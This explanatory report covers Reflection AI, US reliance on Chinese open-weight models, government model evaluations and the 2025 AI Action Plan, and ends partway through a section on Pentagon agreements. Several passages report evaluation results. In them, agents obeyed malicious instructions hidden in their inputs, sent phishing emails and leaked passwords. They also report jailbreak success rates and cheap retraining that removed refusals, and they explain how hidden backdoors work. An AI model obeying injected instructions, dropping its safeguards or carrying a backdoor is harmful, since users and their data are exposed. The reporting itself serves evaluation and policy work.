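# Reflection AI, US-China AI competition and the 2025 AI Action Plan

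## Reflection AI and its case against relying on Chinese open models

Reflection AI is a New York company that develops large language models. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded it in 2024. It began with coding agents, programs that carry out software work with little supervision. Since October 2025 it has presented itself as an American developer of open models, which anyone can download, competing with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. The White House had already made American open models a policy aim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives investigated why American firms were adopting Chinese open models. Reflection released its first large model, Beam, in October 2026.

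### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the model produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their requests to the developer's servers or a partner's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so a company can run the model on its own machines, retrain it on its own data and keep using it regardless of what the developer later decides.

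Strictly defined, "open source" also requires releasing enough training code and information about the data for outsiders to study how the model was made and rebuild it. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet that standard. Many writers use the term more loosely. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, for instance, calls DeepSeek open source because some of its weights and code are public.

Reflection is an open-weight developer. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model commercially, but the company has not released its complete pretraining data or training pipeline (Turing Post, 2026). Buyers can therefore examine the finished model but not how it was made.

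### From coding agents to an open American model

Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers and worked on AlphaGo and its successors, which mastered Go and other board games. Laskin led work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, for Google's Gemini. They started Reflection around the beginning of March 2024 and said nothing in public for a year. In March 2025 they disclosed $130 million of funding and a plan to build a "superintelligent" autonomous coding system, then extend the method to other computer work. Their first product, Asimov, followed in July 2025. It is meant to answer engineers' questions about large bodies of code, but eight months later Turing Post found only a waitlist that visitors could not join.

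On 9 October 2025 the company announced that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion and that it now aimed to build open models at the frontier. In April 2026, when the company had still not released a large model, Laskin confirmed a new valuation of $25 billion, excluding new investment.

Antonoglou's explanation for the change starts with an engineering problem. Reflection specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method needs a strong base model, and Antonoglou thought Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was too weak. "The whole Western ecosystem was missing a powerful open base model," he told Turing Post.

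The word "Western" matters because strong open base models did exist, but they were Chinese. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI of Beijing. The engineering reason therefore explains Reflection's change of aim only if one already considers a Chinese base unacceptable, which is a political and commercial judgement.

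In an October 2025 interview with TechCrunch, Laskin argued that unless America acted, others would build the models that become the world's standard, and he pointed to DeepSeek and Qwen. He added that Western companies and governments often will not use Chinese models because of the possible legal consequences, which leaves them at a disadvantage. For the full case to hold, a model's Chinese origin must also be a risk in itself, and an American lab, with better access to chips, must be able to overtake the Chinese developers. According to *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), Antonoglou hoped Reflection would release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" during 2026.

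### How far Chinese models have spread

The most detailed evidence on American use of Chinese models comes from two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, which opened an inquiry in April 2026 and reported on 20 November. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they asked, among other things, whether US policy leaves American firms to choose between expensive or proprietary domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees put Chinese models at 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on the leading open-model repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

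*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to compute and operate. The article also reports that neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending data would miss almost all of this use.

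Downloads are also only a rough guide to use, since automated systems may fetch the same weights repeatedly and one copy can serve millions of people. They vary widely between models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had less than 5 percent of the downloads that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, had at the same age. An American open model could therefore attract users when a large company released one.

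Wide use of a model makes it a standard only if it is hard to switch to another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare the situation to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms makers whose equipment Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They think models could be a worse problem, because engineers can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products. Composer 2 supports this concern, since the public learned of its Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. The committees also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

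The Huawei analogy probably overstates how hard it would be to stop using Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. A firm that has downloaded weights also keeps them if the terms change, though it risks losing access to the next version. This is a real form of dependence, but a much looser one than that of a telephone network full of Huawei radios.

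### Who may not use them

The claim that Western firms cannot use Chinese models for legal reasons is wrong as a general statement about private companies. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all used them, and in the parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees do not allege that any of the three broke a law. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, on its Entity List, but that list restricts what Americans may export to a company and does not by itself forbid them to download its models.

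Several states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, in orders that apply to public employees but not private firms. The House chairmen want to go much further. Their 12 recommendations, described in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That the chairmen had to propose this suggests that no such rule yet covers the whole federal government. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving through Congress in September 2026 but was not yet law.

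This part of Laskin's case is in some tension with his warning about a global standard. If Western firms refused Chinese models, those models could hardly become the standard in the West, and the House committees are alarmed because firms do use them. The two claims are consistent only if they concern different buyers, with governments, and companies that sell to them or fear future rules, avoiding Chinese models while everyone else adopts them. Reflection hopes to sell to the buyers that avoid them.

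### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models, a task the AI Action Plan gave it. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance.

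By May 2026 the price finding had turned round. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the nearest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluators also measured the lag in capability, with a method borrowed from the scoring of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

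σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results at once yields one ability score per model. On the scale CAISI uses, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any one task were about 14 times as good. V4 came out level with GPT-5, a model eight months older.

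By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is only about two months behind. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers cannot train towards a test they have never seen, which is a good reason to give CAISI's estimate more weight. CAISI's estimate is also close to an outside one from the research group Epoch AI, which put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the Select Committee.

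The gap has since looked smaller in places. CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, relying on a ranking for front-end coding, a narrow skill. British and American government testers found K3 well behind at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. By September, however, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had thought too dangerous for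 general release five months earlier. The House committees cite that report as a sign that the old assumption of a safe six-month margin has failed in cybersecurity.

All of these comparisons are between Chinese models and closed American frontier models. Reflection competes with other open models, and American open models trail Chinese ones. The highest-placed American open-weight model was tenth in the independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models, so American customers who wanted the strongest model they could run themselves had good reason to pick a Chinese one. This gap is the best-supported part of Reflection's case, and it doesn't depend on claims about espionage or censorship.

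The same ranking raises a problem for the premise about chips, because if better chips were enough, American open models should already lead. One reply is that the American labs with the most computing power mostly keep their best weights private, so nobody has yet put comparable resources behind an open model. Reflection is making that bet. In June 2026 it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months. But Chinese labs may also need fewer chips because they copy. US security agencies assessed in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the agencies are right, every advance at the American frontier gives Chinese labs more to learn from, and a lead in chips is a smaller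 advantage than it seems. Beam is the first evidence on Reflection's side.

### Is Chinese provenance a risk in itself?

The concern people mention first, that data will flow to China, is the weakest one for downloaded models. In April 2025 the Select Committee called DeepSeek a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", but CyberScoop's account shows that the charge concerned DeepSeek's website and app, which send what users type to the company's servers. A downloaded model running on an American server need not send data anywhere else. The House committees conceded in 2026 that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces this risk. Reflection promises customers control over their data through self-hosting, but a company that hosts Qwen itself gets the same control.

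Chinese open models can remain censored even when users run the weights themselves. CAISI measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked about sensitive subjects. Kimi K2 Thinking did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and hardly at all in Spanish or Arabic. The comparison also included one Qwen model, Qwen3-Next-80B, but NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists no separate evaluation of Qwen, which is a notable gap given who uses it. A 7 percent rate on political questions hardly matters to an American firm that summarises support calls in English, though it might matter a lot to a ministry that wants a national assistant.

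Critics of the alarm over Chinese open models reply that users can retrain the models to remove refusals and slanted answers. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained for this purpose. Retraining can change what a model refuses at little cost. The House report describes testers who spent about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model on harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A slanted account of history is harder to fix than a refusal, because the person retraining the model has to notice the slant first. Still, retraining seems to be an adequate answer for most commercial purposes.

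The security results are more serious, but they changed between 2025 and 2026. In its 2025 tests, CAISI placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents on frontier American models, and in simulation they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The same model also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A company deploying DeepSeek in 2025 should have worried about these results. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It concludes that the model is probably more robust than other open-weight models, though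 less so than closed American ones. Since one Chinese developer can largely train away this weakness within a year, finding it in one model is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

Some findings count against open-weight models in general. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts such a model can circumvent its safeguards, even if they resist clever prompts. This applies to both Zhipu's models and Beam. An American replacement would not keep these tools from criminals, and a more capable one would make the problem worse.

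Hidden backdoors are the hardest worry to settle. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only on a secret cue, such as a particular phrase or date. A tester who does not know the cue will see a normal model, and nobody can yet inspect billions of weights to find out what they might do. The closest the House report comes to evidence is a finding by independent researchers that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. This is consistent with a backdoor, but it could equally be a side effect of training a model to be evasive on those topics. CAISI, which has a new name on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, now has a formal remit to look for backdoors in foreign models.

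Sceptics answer that the same uncertainty applies to any model, and technically they are right. Beam's training data and pipeline are private, so an outsider cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the model either. But an American company is subject to American courts and has no evident motive to sabotage American customers, whereas Beijing can put pressure on a Chinese developer. That difference may be decisive for a defence ministry. It is a reason to trust the supplier, however, and a buyer who wanted to verify a model for itself would do better with a fully open one such as OLMo.

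### Who gains from the alarm

Reflection sells an alternative to Chinese models, so it profits when customers fear them. The timing of its argument also invites suspicion. DeepSeek's R1 shook American markets in January 2025, two months before Reflection's public launch, yet when Lightspeed, one of Reflection's investors, announced the Series A round, it did not mention openness. Reflection began promoting openness seven months later, when it raised $2 billion. None of this makes the argument false, and the evidence for its stronger parts comes from CAISI and from companies that were reluctant to discuss their suppliers.

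CAISI faces pressures of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the release of its first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates", which overstated the results. For V4, the evaluators chose their benchmarks before they saw the results and published their method, which protects the results from bias fairly well. Future results may deserve more caution, because in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI as a body that had no permanent leader, whose staff reported to the White House, and that had stopped publishing its research.

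### Nvidia as investor, supplier, rival and possible buyer

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has invested $800 million in Reflection, according to the Financial Times. Some of that money returns to Nvidia as demand for its products, because the computing that Reflection is buying from SpaceX runs on Nvidia's GB300 systems. Nvidia also has reason to favor open models in general, whoever makes them, because each firm that hosts its own model needs hardware to run it. CAISI, for example, ran the DeepSeek and Zhipu models on Nvidia chips.

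Nvidia also competes with Reflection. Its Nemotron 3 models are more open than Beam because Nvidia publishes data and software libraries with them. In September 2026, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, Reflection would depend on Nvidia, a competitor, for capital, chips and access to users.

On 10 October 2026, five days after Reflection announced Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in the company or buy it. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the options in that report, including an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company, and so might avoid a long regulatory review. Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power,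 with no terms agreed. The Financial Times said an agreement could come within weeks, but by early December neither company had announced one. An acqui-hire would still attract attention, because the Justice Department is already investigating whether Nvidia structured a similar deal with the chip startup Groq to escape antitrust review.

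## How the 2025 AI Action Plan matched Reflection's plans

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Reflection announced its new aim eleven weeks later, on 9 October. The Plan and the announcement give much the same reasons for developing American open models and focus on the same customers. They match less closely on the government's role, because the Plan contains no money for a company like Reflection.

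### The Plan's reasons for open models

In a short section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI," the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) gives three practical reasons for supporting such models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

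The remaining reason is influence abroad. The White House thinks open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, so it wants America to have "leading open models founded on American values". This section of the plan does not mention China or define those values.

The White House leaves the decision to release a model openly to its developer and limits the government's job to creating "a supportive environment". This was mainly a change of attitude. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, President Biden's 2023 order on AI barely addressed open models, except to group them with other models that would need testing before release if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A later report from Biden's Commerce Department was much more favorable to open models. Trump had already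 rescinded Biden's order by July 2025, so the Plan did not need to lift any restriction.

In the Plan, the White House also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* interprets this as a response to the growing popularity of Chinese models. Much of the independent evidence on Reflection's Chinese rivals has since come from CAISI's evaluations, which may be the most useful thing the Plan has given the company.

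### What Reflection announced

Laskin's warning that others would build the world's standard models matches the Plan's "geostrategic" argument, and Reflection's promise of self-hosting addresses the Plan's concern about sensitive data. The customers match too. Reflection expected its revenue to come from large enterprises and from governments building sovereign AI, according to eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*. Startups and academics, who are prominent in the Plan's reasoning, could also use the models, but Reflection did not expect to depend on them for revenue.

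Reflection's plans match the Action Plan least well on research. Reflection said it would publish weights but keep its datasets and training pipelines proprietary, an approach that eWeek compares to those of Meta and the French developer Mistral. With the weights alone, academics can retrain a model, probe its internal workings and test its safeguards, but they need the training data to find out which data produced a behaviour. The White House did not make access to data a condition of its support, so Reflection is within the policy, but fully open models such as OLMo serve the Plan's research goals much better.

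David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed the announcement on X. TechCrunch reported that he welcomed more American open models, predicted that a meaningful share of the global market would prefer them for their cost, customisation and control, and said he wanted the United States to win that category too. He praised this type of model but made no commitment on the government's behalf. He also emphasised customer demand, while Reflection puts more weight on the danger of relying on China.

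The dates allow for the possibility that the Plan changed Reflection's course, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The engineering problem that Antonoglou described to Turing Post arose with Llama 4, three months before the Plan. Founders may prefer to give a technical explanation over a political one, and investors may have found a $2 billion round easier to support once the White House had adopted the same aim. Nobody involved has said so publicly, as far as the record shows.

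It is less likely that Reflection influenced the Plan. While officials were drafting it in the first half of 2025, Reflection was still promoting autonomous coding and would have been an odd advocate for open weights. The simplest explanation is that the White House and Reflection were both reacting to DeepSeek.

### The five recommended actions

The White House recommended five actions on open models:

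1. Develop a financial market for compute, so that startups and academics can buy large amounts without long contracts.
2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF).
3. Lay the foundations for running NAIRR permanently.
4. Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).
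5. Bring companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, led by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in the Commerce Department.

None of these measures pays a private lab to train a model. A working compute market could lower Reflection's costs, and the NTIA's work might bring it some users, though not the large customers it wants. NAIRR mainly serves universities. Reflection could contribute models to it, but the programme isn't meant to support organisations like Reflection.

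Reflection has more to gain from the parts of the Plan about government purchasing. The White House wanted a procurement system that would let any agency choose among several models and customise them, and customisation favours open weights. The Plan also says agencies should contract only with developers of frontier language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", a condition that applies to American developers too. Trump signed an order to that effect on the day the Plan was released.

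Progress on the five actions has been uneven, with NAIRR the furthest along. Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* notes its bipartisan support in Congress, and the NSF invited bids in 2025 to run a permanent operations centre. The strategic plan seems to be late. On 20 August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably this one. She also found that the White House had left open-weight AI off its new list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Such a list need not name every branch of AI, but the omission fits poorly with the Action Plan's claim that open models have "geostrategic value".

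There is only indirect evidence on whether the government delivered the compute market and the NTIA's work with small firms. In July 2026 Reflection and 24 other organisations signed an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. These requests are close to the first three actions in the Plan, so the signatories probably didn't think the government had delivered them. Around the same time Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which suggests it was still choosing its methods.

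In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, the American non-profit behind OLMo, to build fully open models for science. About half of the money was federal, from the NSF. The grant fits the Plan's argument that open models help academic research, but it gives little reason to expect similar support for a venture-backed company that keeps its data private.

### How Reflection got its compute

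The White House said that anyone who wants large-scale compute must often sign a long contract with a hyperscaler (a giant cloud company), which most academics and many startups cannot afford. It proposed a market for compute modeled on commodity markets, where buyers can pay today's price for immediate delivery (a spot market) or fix a price now for later delivery (a forward market).

Reflection's agreement with SpaceX shows both the obstacle and a private way round it. The company pays about $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029. That is 42 months, which gives the headline figure:

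42 × $150 million = $6.3 billion.

At that rate, the $2 billion that Reflection raised in October 2025 would last a little over 13 months. Very few startups could sign such a contract, so the White House was right that these contracts shut startups out.

However, because either side can cancel, the firm commitment is much smaller than the headline figure. If neither side can give its 90 days' notice until the first three months are over, Reflection is bound for about six months, or $900 million, a seventh of the total. The right to cancel protects Reflection if its revenue disappoints, but it also means SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, could take the machines back on 90 days' notice, perhaps in the middle of a training run. A forward market would offer Reflection the guaranteed supply at a known price that it still lacks.

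Reflection also has a $1 billion computing deal with Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of the Russian internet firm Yandex. Neither supplier is one of the usual hyperscalers. Both deals are private contracts, which Reflection has so far funded with investors' money, and there is no public sign that a federal programme arranged or subsidised either. Federal policy may have helped in general ways, for instance through faster permits for data centres, but that would have helped every American AI company.

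### Exporting American AI

The Plan's export programme is closer to Reflection's business. The White House wanted to offer allies the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, so that they would not turn to China. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies and select some. Bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation would then help arrange deals that met American security requirements. On the day the Plan was released, Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme. The department began in October 2025 by asking industry how the programme should work.

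A government that wants sovereign AI has reason to prefer an American model it can run itself over one it can reach only through an American company's servers. Reflection named such governments as customers from the start, and it has since pursued a project in South Korea. But it makes only the models, so it would need partners for the chips, data centres and applications. Nvidia is the natural partner for chips.

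The White House hopes to turn America's lead in AI into an "enduring global alliance", but exporting open weights is in tension with that goal. A country that has downloaded an open model can stop dealing with the developer, so any lasting tie would have to come from chips, support contracts or the country's desire for the next version. That freedom makes Reflection's offer attractive to a foreign ministry, but it also gives the United States less influence than a closed service would, if the ministry were willing to buy one.

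### The exemption from pre-release reviews

In August 2026 several news organisations reported that the administration had exempted American open models from pre-release security reviews. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), established the reviews. Under the order, officials create a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that some defenders can prepare before everyone else has the model. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

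The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The exemption is in a separate framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August but did not publish. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unavailable on 13 October and that its coverage remained unclear. The public therefore knows its terms only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

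These accounts mostly agree. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and it states that it places no restrictions on open models after release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as one for open models made by American companies. The difference matters little in practice, since a Chinese lab has no reason to volunteer for an NSA test. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials also told companies they might add open models later.

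Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem, so an exemption still has value. They had recent reason to be cautious, because the government had abruptly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June.

Even so, the exemption probably changed little for Reflection at the time. Ramkumar's sources thought that even SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit their models, and Reflection had yet to release a large one. The exemption could even do harm. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Some people feared that customers would drift towards closed models that looked "government-approved". That would hurt Reflection more than most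 companies, because it wants to sell to cautious buyers.

It is unclear whether Reflection lobbied for the exemption, but it did have access to officials. *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed Reflection, OpenAI and Anthropic on the draft order on 19 May. The open letter Reflection signed, dated eleven days before the August meeting, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but it does not mention the framework or ask for an exemption from it. The accounts from Axios and Mitchell do not describe Reflection as playing any part in the decision.

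Others had more obvious influence than Reflection. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the framework meeting. Sacks had left the White House by June, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with keeping the reviews voluntary and limiting them to 30 days. Reflection's side won, but there's no evidence that Reflection was the reason.

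How the government treats Chinese open models could matter far more to the company. In 2025 officials considered an order that would have let American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Unlike the August exemption, such a rule would push customers towards Reflection. But Reflection's interests do not always conflict with those of Chinese labs. The letter it signed also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow legal remedies against its abuse, while senior officials were increasingly describing Chinese distillation as theft.

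### Whether open weights are safer

Reflection has argued since October 2025 that openness improves safety, as eeNews Europe reported in *Reflection raises 2B to build frontier open intelligence*. The July letter argues more fully that many outside researchers can study an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that only its owner can see. It adds that defenders need models of similar strength because attackers will use advanced AI in any case.

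Critics answer that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that anyone can strip out their safeguards. The testers who retrained Zhipu's model showed that this is cheap to do. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, but the comparison holds for only some flaws. Having more people look for flaws makes a model safer for its users but does much less to protect the people someone might use it against. If researchers discover that a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, the developer can release a better version, and users will want it because the flaw was hurting them. If they discover that the model is good at breaking into computer networks, a new version does not help, since an attacker will keep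 the old one.

Like the critics, Sacks pointed out that nobody can roll back an open model after release, but he favoured the opposite policy. In remarks carried by Webull, he said he feared that regulators would one day hold open models to the same safety standards as closed ones, which open models could not meet, and so shut them off. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) similarly defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different life cycles, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection.

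This objection is reasonable against rules that depend on monitoring or withdrawing a model, but weak against a test before release. If a developer cannot withdraw a model, a warning can make a difference only before release. The June order calls for a test of what a model can do, which testers can measure with the safeguards off. That answers Tech Brew's suggestion that a review would be ineffective because users can remove safeguards. Early access for defenders would also be more useful for an open model, because attackers get the full weights on the day of release.

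The better argument for the exemption is about competition. According to Tech Brew, the more likely motive was to encourage American companies to build open models against China's, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. On that view, the government is accepting some security risk in exchange for more American open models. Reducing that risk would be a modest burden for Reflection, which would wait at most 30 days, and only for a model strong enough to cross the NSA's threshold.

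## Reflection's agreements with US agencies and its offer to other governments

Between March and May 2026, Reflection announced agreements with a South Korean retail group, the US military and the Department of Energy. It did not release Beam, its first large model, until October. The agreements are good evidence that officials wanted an American open-weight supplier, but they are weak evidence of the quality of Reflection's models, because the public had no models to judge at the time.

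### What a government would be buying

A government that uses a closed model depends on a supplier that can change the model, raise the price or end the service. With open weights, the government has its own copy. Its engineers can train that copy further on records that must not leave a classified network, and the copy keeps working if Reflection goes bankrupt or falls out with the government.

Suppliers of closed models can also install them on isolated government networks, so a government doesn't need open weights for secrecy alone. But open weights let a customer keep or alter the model without anyone's permission.

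Anyone may download Reflection's model for free, which makes it harder for the company to earn money from it. Antonoglou told Heath that the business is built around "sovereign AI" for companies and nations. In practice, this means charging for the work of choosing and installing hardware, adapting the model to the customer's data and keeping the system running. FutureSearch, which forecasts the prospects of AI companies, also lists a sales channel through Dell's AI Factory, which offers packaged systems that customers can run on site.

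A cloud company or consultancy could offer the same services using the same weights, without having paid to train them. Reflection would have to rely on knowing its model better than anyone else, and on customers wanting a close relationship with the company building the next version.

The three agreements are at an early stage:

| Partner | Announced | Form | Published price | Known delivery by early December 2026 |
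|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinsegae Group, South Korea | 16 March 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | None | None; the data centre was still a plan in November |
| US Department of War | 1 May 2026 | "Agreement"; legal form not published | None | None announced |
| US Department of Energy | 22 May 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | None | None announced |

### The Department of Energy

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and quantum computers. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), Reflection will provide models that the Energy Department can customise for its own data, and will use the department's computing power as the research projects deploy it. The announcement calls Reflection the "foundational intelligence layer" for the department's 17 national laboratories. The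 work could range from fusion energy to nuclear data analysis.

The commitment looks smaller in Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, and Reflection wrote only that it "is prepared to equip" the laboratories' scientists. Neither side answered Hansen's request for comment. Such memoranda usually record intentions without obliging anyone to spend money, and others from the same programme fit that pattern. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes one meant "to explore opportunities" for further work. Scale AI (2026), which supplies training data and software to AI developers, calls its own a framework for sharing information and planning joint projects. Nothing public suggests that Reflection's memorandum contains firmer terms, though it could.

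Reflection is one of several suppliers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the mission's earlier partners. It also states that any products will be "architecture-agnostic", which suggests the department does not want to depend on one company's technology.

Laskin told Axios that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", and compared this to doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. The department evidently disagrees, since it has signed up the main developers of closed models for the same mission. A narrower version of his argument is sound. A laboratory that wants to retrain a model on restricted nuclear data, or find out why it gave a particular answer, can do much more if it has the weights. However, Reflection has kept its training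 data private, so scientists still couldn't inspect everything that went into the model.

It's also unclear whether the Genesis Mission will pay Reflection anything. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed to provide the mission with more than $800 million in support, but the public summary gives no figure for Reflection. The company may gain access to government computers, scientific users and a good reference for other customers, but none of these is revenue.

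### The classified networks

On the morning of 1 May, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. It added an eighth company, Oracle, a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

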